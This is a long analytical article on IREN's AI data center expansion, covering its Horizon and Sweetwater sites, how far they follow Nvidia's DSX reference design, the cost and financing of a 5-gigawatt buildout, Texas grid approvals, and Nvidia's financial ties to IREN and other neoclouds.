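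Besides the live substation, IREN cites a signed interconnection agreement as securing its power. In February it told analysts that the agreement secured the full 2 gigawatts regardless of the outcome of the Texas grid operator's new group study, according to MarketBeat. By November Draper said that both sites were included in that study. He also said that both were under construction and that IREN obtains permits as the work proceeds. IREN's 2027 plans include no computers at Sweetwater 2, so construction there is probably at an early stage.

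The first phase also needs chips, and Roberts said Vera Rubin GPUs would be extremely scarce in 2027. He said IREN had deliberately not bought all of its GPUs for that year in advance. Waiting lets IREN sign a customer before it spends the money, and it expects to pass on any price rise through the rental rate. But a hall designed for Vera Rubin could be ready before IREN has enough racks to fill it.

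### What IREN says it uses from DSX

The clearest evidence that IREN uses DSX concerns software. On the November call, an analyst asked how Nvidia's software had affected efficiency. Chief financial officer Anthony Lewis replied that IREN uses MaxLPS to install more GPUs per megawatt. He added that Nvidia was studying higher operating temperatures, which would leave more of a site's power for computing.

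This goes further than Nvidia's announcements, which had named IREN as a user of DSX OS but left it off a list of MaxLPS users. Lewis didn't say where IREN runs MaxLPS, on how many GPUs, or how many extra machines it has allowed. IREN also seems to need Nvidia's permission to use the control program inside MaxLPS in production.

IREN's published GPU numbers don't yet show the effect of MaxLPS. Its 2025 estimate and its May 2026 plan both come to about 19,000 GB300s per Horizon building, and a gain of 40% would raise that to nearly 27,000. But both figures are older than MaxLPS, and Microsoft's contract may fix the number of GPUs in those buildings. IREN could be using the software at Prince George, or planning to use it in halls it hasn't filled yet. A count of racks and a power reading from one site would show whether the software is in use there.

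IREN is still in talks about DSX buildings. An analyst from Cantor Fitzgerald asked whether it was considering modular data centers such as Nvidia's DSX designs. Roberts said that IREN had set up a team about nine months earlier to study construction methods, including ways to connect more ready-made components on site. He said the team was in close discussions with Nvidia about how to implement the DSX designs. He announced no order, site or date. An order would have been early anyway, since Foxconn's first DSX PODs aren't due until 2027.

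Horizon 1 also has Nvidia's Exemplar Cloud status for its GB300 racks, which is good evidence about the computers' performance but not about the building's design.

### Do any of the buildings follow the reference design?

Probably none of the 93 MW in operation follows DSX. IREN began building Horizon 1, the most modern part of that capacity, around June 2025, if the 14 months of construction ended with delivery in August 2026. Nvidia launched DSX in October 2025 and published the Vera Rubin reference design in March 2026.

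| | Horizon 1 | Nvidia's Vera Rubin example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Construction from about June 2025 | Design published in March 2026 |
| Racks | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
| Size | 50 MW of IT load in three halls | 250 MW class with four halls |
| Power per rack | Up to 200 kW | 198 to 330 kW, depending on configuration |
| Cooling | Liquid | Liquid, supplied at 45 °C |

Horizon 1 has a good deal in common with the DSX design, as any building for dense Nvidia racks would. It could later hold Vera Rubin racks if software kept each one under 200 kW, although Nvidia plans for peaks of 227 kW. These similarities don't make it a DSX building, and IREN hasn't published a comparison of it with the detailed DSX plans.

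Horizons 2 to 4 also hold GB300s, and IREN began work on Horizon 2 before DSX existed. Roberts said the new liquid-cooled buildings at Mackenzie would use the same design IREN had already delivered, which suggests that its standard building is still its own Horizon design, at least for smaller sites. That choice is sensible, since IREN's crews know the design and Microsoft has accepted one building that uses it, but it makes IREN less likely to follow DSX in everything it builds after May 2026.

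The air-cooled halls are further from the reference design, which is for liquid-cooled racks. But Roberts said most of IREN's recent contracts were for air-cooled capacity at Childress, where Nvidia is renting 60 MW. IREN's business can grow quickly while it fills these halls, without adding any buildings that follow the DSX plans.

That leaves the first phase of Sweetwater 1 as the best candidate. It has the right generation of chips, its 200 MW of IT load is close to the size of Nvidia's example, and IREN began construction after Nvidia had published the design. It is therefore plausible that the building will follow DSX closely. But IREN could instead fill a larger version of its Horizon building with Vera Rubin racks and call the result DSX-aligned. A layout that uses Nvidia's Scalable Units, or a statement from IREN's engineers about which parts of the facilities design they adopted,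 would be much better evidence than the choice of chips. In the highlights and management comments of its August results, IREN doesn't mention DSX, even where it reports progress at Sweetwater.

### The Canadian halls and their critics

A site can serve customers well without following DSX, but IREN's older sites have also had mixed reviews for how well they serve customers. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis criticized the sites at Prince George and Mackenzie but viewed the Texas builds more favorably.

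The split matches the history of the buildings. IREN built its Canadian halls for bitcoin mining and designed the Horizon buildings for AI from the start. The air-cooled halls at Childress, Texas, also began as mining halls, so a good opinion of the Horizon buildings doesn't necessarily apply to them. These air-cooled halls will supply about two-fifths of the capacity IREN plans to add in 2027.

Mackenzie is also a large part of IREN's near-term plans. In August IREN announced $2.4 billion of financing for the air-cooled expansion there, enough to pay for 90% of the GPUs. If customers found the site unreliable, IREN could owe them credits or damages, and IREN warns in its filings that service failures could let customers end their contracts.

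So far customers have kept renting. Lewis said in November that customers had signed new multi-year contracts for IREN's older H100 GPUs at twice the original price. Those GPUs are almost certainly at Prince George, the only site where IREN had a working GPU business before Horizon 1. The renewals are some evidence that the site is good enough for its customers, but weaker evidence than in a normal market, because customers who can't find GPUs elsewhere may stay in a hall they would otherwise leave.

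## Can IREN get the money and grid access for 5 gigawatts?

At the prices IREN has been paying, 5 gigawatts of gross power filled with Nvidia computers would cost roughly $150 billion. In early December 2026 the stock market valued the company at about $6 billion. IREN doesn't need all the money at once, and lenders and customers pay for most of its GPUs, but in November it was still looking for $6 billion to get through its fiscal year. Grid access is less of a problem, although the Sweetwater campus in Texas, which accounts for 40% of the 5 gigawatts, still has to pass a state audit.

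### What a gigawatt costs

The Microsoft contract gives the most useful price. On its February results call, IREN put the GPUs and related hardware for the contract at $5.8 billion and data center construction at about $3 billion, according to Statementdog's account of the call, *IREN Ltd (IREN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. The four Horizon buildings for Microsoft have 200 MW of IT load, so the hardware cost $29 million per megawatt. Construction cost $15 million per megawatt if the $3 billion was all for those buildings, but it isn't clear which sites it covers.

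| | 1 GW of IT load | 5 GW gross (3.3 GW of IT load) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and related hardware | $29 billion | $97 billion |
| Buildings, power and cooling | $15 billion | $50 billion |
| Total | $44 billion | $147 billion |

If the 5 gigawatts were IT load instead of gross power, the total would be $220 billion. Neither figure includes interest or the cost of replacing GPUs when they become outdated. Chief financial officer Anthony Lewis expects GPUs to keep getting more expensive because memory and storage drives are scarce, according to 金融界. Converted mining halls should cost less than new Horizon buildings, but most of the 5 gigawatts would need new buildings.

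At these prices, IREN's target of 0.8 gigawatts of IT load by the end of 2027 would cost $35 billion. IREN's accounts suggest that this estimate is at least in the right range. The company had $12.3 billion of property and equipment at the end of September and planned to spend another $15 billion by June 2027. That totals about $27 billion, with six months of spending left before the target date.

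Even if Nvidia bought all the shares it has the right to buy, its $2.1 billion would cover 1.4% of the $147 billion. That would pay for about 72 MW of gross capacity, slightly less than one Horizon building.

### How IREN pays for its GPUs

IREN pays for most of its GPUs with money from customers and lenders. Customers pay part of their rent before service starts, and lenders provide much of the rest, with the GPUs and the customer's contract as collateral. For the Microsoft contract, $1.9 billion of prepayments and a $3.6 billion loan covered about 95% of the hardware cost, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

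| | Microsoft contract | Mackenzie expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Interest rate | 6.0% on average | 9.0%, fixed |
| Share of GPU cost the loan covers | 62% | 90% |
| Yearly interest on the full loan | $216 million | $216 million |

The Mackenzie loan is a third smaller than the loan for the first project but costs the same in interest. Lenders to the first project rely on payments from Microsoft, one of the safest borrowers in the world. The customers at Mackenzie, in British Columbia, don't have investment-grade credit ratings, so lenders charge a higher rate for the risk. If a customer stopped paying, the lenders might have to recover their money by selling used GPUs.

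IREN's customers are paying a larger share of the GPU cost in advance. In August IREN reported that recent customers were prepaying 45% to 55%, and a customer that signed a five-year contract this fall agreed to prepay 90%. This funding is cheap, but it is mostly revenue received early, so IREN still has to run the machines for years after it has spent the money.

Buildings are harder to finance this way. IREN has paid for them largely by selling shares and convertible notes. Lenders accept little or no interest on the notes because they hope to exchange them for shares that have risen in price. Converge Digest reported one $1 billion issue that paid no interest. Most of IREN's $10.2 billion of debt consists of such notes, and most of it isn't due until 2032 or later.

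A falling share price makes both methods more expensive. Existing noteholders are more likely to want their cash back when the notes fall due, and new ones will ask for better terms. IREN could therefore find lenders for its GPUs and still struggle to pay for the halls that house them. Those halls would cost about $50 billion for the full 5 gigawatts.

### The $6 billion gap

IREN spent about $5 billion on construction and equipment in the quarter to September 2026 and planned to spend another $15 billion by the end of its fiscal year in June 2027. It had about $9 billion in cash and undrawn loans, which left $6 billion to find. The summary of *Hold IREN Between $11.50 and $17* (Sirois, 2026) describes the whole $15 billion as unfunded, but the article itself also gives the gap as $6 billion.

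In August IREN counted $14 billion of cash, committed loans and prepayments. The drop to $9 billion is about the size of the quarter's spending, so IREN seems to have added little new funding. It also cut its spending plans, which co-chief executive Daniel Roberts blamed on the state of the financial markets. He said IREN wouldn't pursue growth at any cost.

IREN listed possible funding sources worth $12 billion to $15 billion that don't involve selling shares or convertible notes. It wants to borrow against the Horizon buildings first, and against the air-cooled GPUs at Childress that it will rent to Nvidia and an AI lab. Lenders often finance finished buildings with reliable tenants, so this part of the plan is believable. But the larger total is only indicative, and it relies partly on $10 billion of data centers that IREN expects to own free of loans by June 2027, up from about $6 billion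 in September.

Closing the gap wouldn't be enough to reach the 2027 target, because IREN doesn't seem to have ordered GPUs yet for roughly 0.2 of the 0.8 gigawatts. At $29 million per megawatt, those GPUs would cost another $5.8 billion, though IREN's spending plans may already include some of this.

After 2027, the other 2.5 gigawatts of IT load would cost about $111 billion. IREN raised around $19 billion in the 12 months before its November results. At that pace, raising the $111 billion would take almost six years. IREN also raised much of the $19 billion when its shares were worth several times as much.

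### The backlog and contract prices

Customers have signed contracts for $20.3 billion of future service, which IREN calls its backlog. The backlog rose 22% in the September quarter. 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026) breaks it down as follows:

| Customer | Backlog | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $9.6 billion | 47% |
| Nvidia | $3.4 billion | 17% |
| AI developers, labs and resellers | $7.2 billion | 36% |

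Microsoft and Nvidia together account for almost two-thirds. Both can easily afford to pay, which is why lenders like these contracts, but a dispute with either would make it harder for IREN to borrow for everything else. News that Microsoft was reviewing its smaller cloud suppliers helped push IREN's shares down 17% on 5 November.

Newer contracts bring in much more money per megawatt. The table shows estimates of how long each contract takes to repay its costs, using the hardware and building prices above and IREN's gross margin of 86% before depreciation. The estimates leave out interest and head office costs.

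| Five-year contract | Yearly revenue per MW of IT load | Years to repay GPUs | Years to repay GPUs and building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $9.7 million | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Signed in the September quarter | About $17 million | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Signed after the quarter | $22 million | 1.5 | 2.3 |

On these assumptions, Microsoft's contract doesn't quite pay for both the GPUs and the buildings within its five years. IREN could still avoid a loss, since it designs its data centers to last at least 20 years and could rent out the old GPUs again. The newest contract would pay for both in less than half its term. The estimates for newer contracts are probably too favorable, because their GPUs may cost more than Microsoft's. IREN itself puts the payback on GPUs at about two years for contracts above $20 million per megawatt.

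These prices are the best argument that IREN can finance more sites. If 600 MW earned $20 million per megawatt and Microsoft's 200 MW earned its current rate, together they would bring in about $14 billion a year. Much of that would go to operating costs and loan repayments, but the rest could pay for new buildings. However, IREN hasn't sold all of its 2027 capacity. When an analyst asked in November how much of the extra 500 MW was under contract, Roberts named Nvidia and an AI lab but gave no total.

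### Nvidia's $70 option

IREN's shares have moved a long way from the $70 at which Nvidia may buy them.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Rise needed to reach $70 | Market value of 30 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | $56.85 | 23% | $1.7 billion |
| 7 October | About $38.70 | 81% | $1.2 billion |
| 5 November | $18.03 | 288% | $541 million |
| Early December | $14.48 | 383% | $434 million |

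The last price comes from Sirois. The shares are volatile, and InTickers' *IREN Limited (IREN) Stock Analysis* put the price at $21.64 around 8 November, before it fell again. Nvidia has no financial reason to use its right at any of these prices. In early December it would have paid $2.1 billion for shares it could buy on the market for $434 million. At the highest price of the previous 12 months, $70.71, it would have gained only $21 million.

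Nvidia loses nothing by waiting, because its right lasts until May 2031. To reach $70 by then, the shares would have to rise about 43% a year from their December price. This is possible for such a volatile stock, but IREN can't count on it. The right gives Nvidia less reason to help IREN than it did in May, because a moderate recovery in the share price wouldn't make the right worth exercising. Nvidia's chip sales and its own rental contract give it stronger reasons to help.

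The low share price hurts IREN more than Nvidia. To raise $6 billion by selling shares at $14.48, IREN would have to issue 414 million new shares, more than the 399 million that already exist. At the price on 7 May, it would have had to issue 106 million.

### Batch Zero

A data center needs permission to draw power as well as money. By mid-2026, large customers had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for more than 438 gigawatts. That is about five times the grid's record demand, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). Developers will never build most of these projects, but planners can't easily tell which ones will be built, and each new site affects how much power the lines can carry to nearby sites.

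ERCOT therefore decided to study large requests in groups. Batch Zero is the first group, for sites of 75 MW or more that meet certain conditions. In August ERCOT (2026) counted about 205 gigawatts as eligible, still more than twice the record demand. It sorts each project into one of three categories:

- **Base load** has already been through enough study for ERCOT to include it in its picture of the future grid. The term usually means steady demand, but here it is only a label for this category.
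- **Studied load** has to wait for the group study to find out how much power it can have.
- Other projects don't qualify and have to wait for a later batch.

On 8 September IREN (2026) announced that ERCOT had conditionally included both Sweetwater 1 and Sweetwater 2 as base load. This is the best category for getting the site's full 2 gigawatts. IREN also said the first phase would have a gross capacity of 300 MW, slightly below the 330 MW its overall targets imply, and was due in the last quarter of 2027.

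A project with conditional status may have to pass the state's verification, correct the technical model of how it will behave on the grid, or get an exception from the state's utility commission. If it fails one of its conditions, it may lose its place, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). IREN hasn't said which conditions apply to Sweetwater.

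IREN argues that its power is secure because it has a signed grid agreement. The agreement puts Sweetwater ahead of most projects in the queue, but it may not be enough to get power on time. When ERCOT stopped approving new data center connections in August, it held up 17 large sites that had completed every other step. IREN's August filing lists ERCOT's new process as a possible cause of delay.

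### The audit and the new governor

ERCOT stopped those approvals because Governor Greg Abbott ordered it and the utility commission on 3 August to audit every data center in the connection process before letting any more proceed. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reported that projects could lose grid access if they didn't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community. The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

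The audit checks whether each project in Batch Zero meets the conditions and collects information on the project's local effects. ERCOT may ask for land deeds, equipment orders, building contracts and proof that the developer has a customer for the power (ERCOT, 2026). IREN should do well on most of this, since it owns the land and has crews at work. It also runs its own computers, so it may count as the customer without having sold Sweetwater's capacity in advance.

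| Date | Step | Importance for Sweetwater |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | ERCOT files both audit reports | Projects that fail lose their place in Batch Zero |
| 17 December 2026 | Utility commission meets | ERCOT may be able to resume approvals afterwards |
| January 2027 | New governor takes office | Possible moratorium |
| 9 April 2027 | Results of the Batch Zero study due, unless the audit delays them | Matters more for studied load |
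| Fall 2027 | Transmission plan for the batch expected | Shows which new lines the grid needs |
| Last quarter of 2027 | IREN's first 300 MW due | Needs the halls, GPUs and power to be ready |

The audit is unlikely to delay the first phase if ERCOT keeps to these dates. Sweetwater 1 already has a live substation, and its first halls are almost a year from completion. Sweetwater 2 is at greater risk of delay because it isn't connected yet. Uncertainty can also raise costs before it causes any delay. The law firm Pillsbury advises developers to treat passing the audit as a condition of financing and customer contracts, as well as of the grid connection.

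Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature protects Texans. *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Hinojosa also wants developers to hire union labor and stop using non-disclosure agreements. Her promise does not specify what the moratorium would cover. In July she called for a ban on new approvals, which would mainly threaten Sweetwater 2 and any later additions. A ban on construction would also stop work on Sweetwater 1 and the unfinished buildings at Childress.

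Courts or legislators might limit such a ban, but a governor can interrupt approvals quickly. ERCOT paused them the same day Abbott issued his order. The length of a moratorium would depend on the legislature, whose regular session starts in January and lasts up to 140 days. A new law could end the ban by the middle of 2027. If the session ended without one, the next regular session would be in 2029.

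These rules affect only part of the 5 gigawatts. About 2.25 gigawatts of IREN's total is outside Texas, in Oklahoma, British Columbia and Spain, and Childress already has its 750 MW connection. But nearly all of the capacity outside Texas is further from completion than Sweetwater, so IREN couldn't easily make up for a long delay in Texas by building faster elsewhere.

### Power cuts in an emergency

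A connected site in Texas can also lose power during grid emergencies. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, a site of 75 MW or more that connects after 2025 must be set up so that its utility can cut its power when ERCOT orders emergency outages. The law probably covers Sweetwater 1, where IREN energized the substation in spring 2026, but Childress connected earlier.

Such emergencies are rare. In the worst recent one, the winter storm of February 2021, ERCOT's outages lasted about three days. A site with no power for 72 hours would lose 0.8% of a year's computing, plus any time its customers spent restarting jobs. Generators could reduce the loss, but backup for a site of more than a gigawatt would be expensive.

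ERCOT also lets large sites connect as loads it can turn down when the grid is short of power. A site that could slow its GPUs on request, for instance with DSX Flex, might suit this arrangement. IREN hasn't announced such a plan for Sweetwater, and may have little need for one if ERCOT keeps the site's base load status.

### Can IREN afford to wait?

Roberts says IREN can wait out the shortage of money. It owns its land and data centers instead of renting them, has few large debts due before 2032, and can hold undeveloped sites cheaply. Roberts estimates that a competitor that started looking for large amounts of power today would have to wait until the 2030s to get it. Contract prices are also rising, so a megawatt IREN sells next year may earn more than one it sold last year. If the stock market doesn't recover, Roberts says, IREN can still raise money from private investors and infrastructure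 funds, or make money from the 5 gigawatts in other ways.

Skeptics point to the share dilution and losses that have accompanied IREN's growth. Sirois notes that IREN's share count has risen from 223 million to 399 million since mid-2025, so someone who owned 1% of the company then would now own about 0.56%. IREN lost $263 million in the September quarter. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and depreciation, was $66 million, while interest on the Microsoft and Mackenzie loans alone would be $108 million a quarter once IREN had drawn them in full. The comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the GPUs those loans pay for weren't earning anything yet, but it shows how much IREN depends on delivering them on time.

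Professional investors disagree too. The fund manager BlackRock increased its stake by about 10% in the third quarter, while the investment firms Situational Awareness and Two Sigma reduced theirs.

IREN's argument for waiting is stronger for land than for buildings it has already promised to customers. It can leave a field in Oklahoma empty for another year at little cost, but if it postponed halls at Childress, it would lose revenue and might have to pay damages. Waiting also makes sense only if computing stays scarce. If other companies build enough capacity to bring rental prices back down to the level of Microsoft's contract, new sites would take more than twice as long to repay their costs, and lenders would have less reason to finance the rest of the 5 gigawatts.

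## Who gains from a data center standard set by the chip supplier?

Nvidia can afford to give away much of the DSX software because it earns far more from chips. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that a 4.25-gigawatt campus would bring the company $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of computers. IREN's 5 gigawatts of gross power would leave about 3.3 gigawatts for computers. At the same rate, filling that capacity once would bring Nvidia roughly $115 billion to $155 billion, with further revenue each time IREN replaced the chips. Builders, equipment makers and lenders could also gain, but there is less evidence for that.

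### The case for one design

A company that designs its own AI data center has to match pumps, power panels and cables to racks that may not be on sale yet. Nvidia knows before anyone else how those racks will behave, so it can test combinations of parts and tell equipment makers what to prepare. Builders could then "simulate the entire factory before you spend a dollar", according to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, in Tech Edition's *NVIDIA DSX gives infrastructure builders a full-stack platform for AI factories*.

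| Party | What it hopes to gain | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More places to install its chips | Eight cloud companies use parts of DSX |
| Builders such as IREN | Less engineering, parts that fit, more output per watt | 35–39% more racks on the same power in two Nvidia tests |
| Equipment makers | Repeat orders for the same products | 13 companies named as contributors in March 2026 |
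| Customers | Capacity that is easier to check and compare | Exemplar Cloud tests the computers, not the building |
| Lenders | Collateral that another tenant could use | No visible effect on IREN's interest rates |
| Power companies | Large customers that can reduce demand on request | Trials on small clusters |

Newcomers probably gain the most. IREN had already designed and delivered Horizon 1 without DSX, so it needs the building plans less than a company with no experience of liquid cooling. IREN may gain more from the software than from the plans. Mirantis, the cloud software company IREN agreed to buy, is adopting parts of DSX OS, according to Tech Edition.

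DSX lets equipment makers produce more, because a factory can make more of one product than of ten custom versions. They already have enough customers without it. In March, Nvidia put the industry's backlog of equipment orders at more than $300 billion, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia releases Vera Rubin DSX AI factory design with broad support*. In return for the higher output, equipment makers have to follow Nvidia's schedule and redesign their products when the racks change.

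Power companies want customers they can connect sooner. Andrés Gluski, chief executive of the power company AES, said in an Nvidia announcement that DSX Flex "supports faster, more efficient growth". AES sells electricity to data centers, so it benefits if utilities accept his claim.

A standard hall appeals to lenders because it should be easier to rent to someone else if the first tenant leaves. Nvidia calls its computers "rentable and financeable" for this reason. But IREN's loans suggest that the tenant matters much more than the design. Nvidia GPUs are the collateral for both the Microsoft and Mackenzie loans, but IREN pays a much higher rate on the Mackenzie loan, where customers have weaker credit. Neither project is in a building designed to DSX, so the loans don't rule out a benefit from the standard.

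Customers might also approve a building with a familiar design faster because they could reuse their earlier checks. But they may still want changes. After accepting Horizon 1, Microsoft asked IREN to rework part of the network for all four buildings.

### Could a DSX hall hold other chips?

The most common worry about a supplier's standard is lock-in, where switching to a competitor later becomes too expensive. In a DSX hall, this risk is small for the expensive outdoor equipment and larger for equipment near the racks.

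| Part of the site | Tied to Nvidia? | Change needed for another company's racks |
|---|---|---|
| Land, grid connection, substation | No | None |
| Outdoor coolers and main pipes | No | Little, if the new racks accept equally warm coolant |
| Coolant connections at the racks | Partly | New hoses and connectors, perhaps a different flow |
| Power supply in the hall | Partly | New cables, and converters if the voltage differs |
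| Floor layout and network | Partly | New rack spacing, switches and fiber |
| MaxLPS | Yes | Different power-control software, or fewer racks |
| Customers' AI programs | Often | Work to adapt and test them |

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, announced a rack called Helios in June 2025 that also links 72 GPUs. Helios is about twice as wide as a normal rack, so an owner couldn't swap Nvidia racks for Helios racks one for one. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, use Google's own links between chips and racks, so they would also need a different network. Google keeps most TPUs in its own data centers but has begun to place some in other companies' buildings.

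MaxLPS ties the owner more closely to Nvidia than the pipes do. A standard DSX hall has 18 blocks of racks. A MaxLPS hall has 24, which is safe only if software keeps the racks' power draw within the hall's supply. AMD's GPUs also accept power caps, but an owner who switched to them would need a control system that could manage thousands of them reliably. Without one, the owner might have to leave a quarter of the blocks empty.

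A rough calculation suggests that the cost of refitting a hall wouldn't stop an owner from switching from Nvidia. For the Microsoft contract, IREN's computers cost about $29 million per megawatt of IT load and its buildings about $15 million. If new racks required changes costing 10% as much as the building, or $1.5 million per megawatt, a competitor could offset that by selling equally good computers for about 5% less. Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, of about 75% in the quarter to October 2026, so competitors have plenty of room to charge less.

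Customers' software is harder to replace because many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. A company such as IREN can't choose chips that its customers don't want. A large AI lab can adapt its programs to other chips, but a small startup may not have the staff to do so. This lock-in existed long before DSX and applies to Nvidia GPUs in any building.

Contracts can also exclude competitors. Nvidia's agreement for PORTS-Pike, a planned campus in Ohio, requires the site to host only Nvidia computers. The May announcement doesn't restrict IREN in this way. IREN's first chance to switch suppliers in a hall will usually come when a customer's contract ends, often after five years. IREN designs its buildings to last at least 20 years, so it could have several chances to switch in each hall.

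### The money between Nvidia and IREN

Nvidia is IREN's supplier and customer, and may become a shareholder. Critics call such arrangements circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to a customer that spends it on the supplier's products. The sales are real, but they can make demand look stronger than it is. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and lost money when many of those customers failed.

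Only some of the payments between Nvidia and IREN fit this description.

| Payment | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to IREN, for computing | $3.4 billion over five years | Signed contract, service due to grow from early 2027 |
| IREN to Dell, for that contract's computers | $1.6 billion | Firm order |
| Microsoft to IREN, for computing | $9.7 billion | Signed contract, first of four buildings accepted |
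| IREN to Dell, for Microsoft's computers | $5.8 billion | Purchase under way |
| Nvidia to IREN, for shares | Up to $2.1 billion | Option that Nvidia can decline |

The rental contract is partly circular. Nvidia pays IREN, IREN pays Dell for computers, and Dell buys the GPUs from Nvidia. Even if Nvidia received all of the $1.6 billion IREN pays Dell, it would get back only 47% of what it pays IREN. It also gets five years of computing, which it says is for its own use. The timing favors Nvidia, because it can record the chip sales around the time of delivery and spread the rent over the next five years.

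The contract is too small to change Nvidia's results much. It averages $170 million a quarter, or 0.15% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for its latest quarter.

It matters more to IREN, but most of IREN's backlog comes from other customers. The largest, Microsoft, pays from a profitable business that doesn't depend on Nvidia's support. AI developers, labs and resellers make up about a third of the backlog, and it is harder to tell whether they depend on that support because IREN mostly doesn't name them. Nvidia may have invested in some of them, in which case part of its money could be reaching IREN through them.

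Nvidia's option to buy IREN shares hasn't financed anything. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Nvidia strategic partnership with IREN targets 5G Watts AI infrastructure buildout* describes the partnership as "driven by" the $3.4 billion contract and the $2.1 billion option, but only the contract gives IREN money it can plan on. The blog also argues that an option protects Nvidia better than owning shares would, and events since May support this. If Nvidia had bought all the shares at $70 in May, it would have been down almost $1.7 billion by early December. Nvidia avoided that loss by holding an option instead, but IREN went without $2.1 billion it could have used.

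### Why critics worry about the total

The concern about circular financing is stronger for Nvidia's deals as a whole. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* reports that by October 2026 Nvidia had put more than that amount at risk to support neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, and calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for them. In *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, the columnist Foroohar (2026) compares Nvidia's financing of its customers to a Jenga tower.

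Nvidia has also given buyers more time to pay. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that the average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the quarter to July 2026, and that customers owed Nvidia $63 billion. He also calculated that Nvidia held shares worth $101 billion in AI startups and neoclouds that buy its chips.

GPU makers often guarantee the future value of GPUs that a customer uses as collateral and buy shares in the same customer, according to a summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report by 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*. The Fed warned that these companies could lose far more in a downturn than their balance sheets suggest. It counted more than $2 trillion of such guarantees and long-term purchase commitments at seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds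 $3 trillion*. This figure is a maximum rather than a forecast of losses.

If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shareholdings would lose value, and lenders might call on its guarantees, all in the same year. A supplier that only sold chips would have just the first of these problems.

Nvidia denies that PORTS-Pike is circular financing. Its answer begins, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." This reasonably describes what happens if all goes well, but a guarantee matters when the tenant can't pay. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI. Its better argument is that demand for computing is real and that it could find another tenant. Rising rental prices support this for now, though they would probably fall in the same downturn that made OpenAI unable to pay.

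In November, news organizations reported that the SEC, the US stock market regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting. The investigation is at an early stage and may end without charges, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). The reports don't identify the exact accounting issues or connect the investigation to IREN. Huang had resigned on 12 November, and chief financial officer Colette Kress is interim chief executive, so a new leader may review how much support Nvidia gives its customers.

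### Cloverleaf, Lancium and SB Energy

IREN is one of many companies that Nvidia has backed to get more sites for its chips. Nvidia agreed to invest $2 billion in the cloud company CoreWeave in January 2026 and the same amount in Nebius in March. Both plan more than 5 gigawatts by 2030, similar to IREN's total, but unlike IREN, they were paid for shares at the start.

In August, Nvidia turned to companies that prepare land and power for others. Large cloud companies can usually arrange land and power themselves, but AI labs often lack the credit history for a 20-year lease, according to Nvidia.

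| Company | Nvidia's money | What Nvidia gets | Link to DSX |
|---|---|---|---|
| IREN | $3.4 billion rental contract, option on $2.1 billion of shares | Computing for its own use, possible stake | Up to 5 GW "DSX-aligned" |
| SB Energy | $1.5 billion investment plus guarantees | Stake, and a campus for Nvidia computers only | DSX platform planned for the Ohio campus |
| Lancium | $2 billion, possibly $1 billion more | Stake of about 20%, rising to 30% | None reported |
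| Cloverleaf | Undisclosed, reportedly several hundred million dollars | Minority stake | Cloverleaf says it will apply DSX |

Nvidia's financial support goes furthest in the SB Energy deal. SB Energy will build and own the PORTS-Pike campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to Nvidia (2026). Nvidia guarantees parts of the rent and power payments for the first 4.25 gigawatts, along with some of the site's future value. The guarantees start as buildings enter service between 2028 and 2030, and shrink as OpenAI pays. They probably help SB Energy borrow for construction, because lenders can rely partly on Nvidia if OpenAI stops paying. The 4.25 gigawatts is IT load, so this first stage is larger than everything IREN could build on its 5 gigawatts of gross power.

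IREN's May agreement included no such guarantee, although the companies were discussing other forms of support. A rent guarantee at Sweetwater would probably help IREN more than the share option, because it could make it easier for IREN to borrow before the buildings are finished.

Lancium develops power for data centers, including OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. It would get an extra $1 billion from Nvidia only if more of its campuses reach certain milestones, including grid connections, according to The Information. Nvidia can use its right to buy IREN shares only as IREN deploys GPUs, which happens much later. Lancium could therefore receive money while a site is still under development, a stage at which IREN would still be looking for funding.

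Cloverleaf arranges sites and electricity for builders to lease to cloud companies and AI developers, according to *Nvidia buys into a third land and power company this month* (Dina, 2026). It doesn't usually run data centers itself. It has developed sites with more than 7 gigawatts of power, according to Channel Insider's *Nvidia Backs Cloverleaf as AI Data Center Power Demand Surges*. Nvidia's customers can use these sites, so Nvidia's investment in Cloverleaf could also help IREN's competitors.

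Nvidia may be able to spread more of the risk among other investors. It has announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock and four other financial companies to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements. Google used a similar method on a smaller scale in 2025, when it guaranteed some of the rent that a cloud company owed TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner, and received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

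### Who checks Nvidia's figures?

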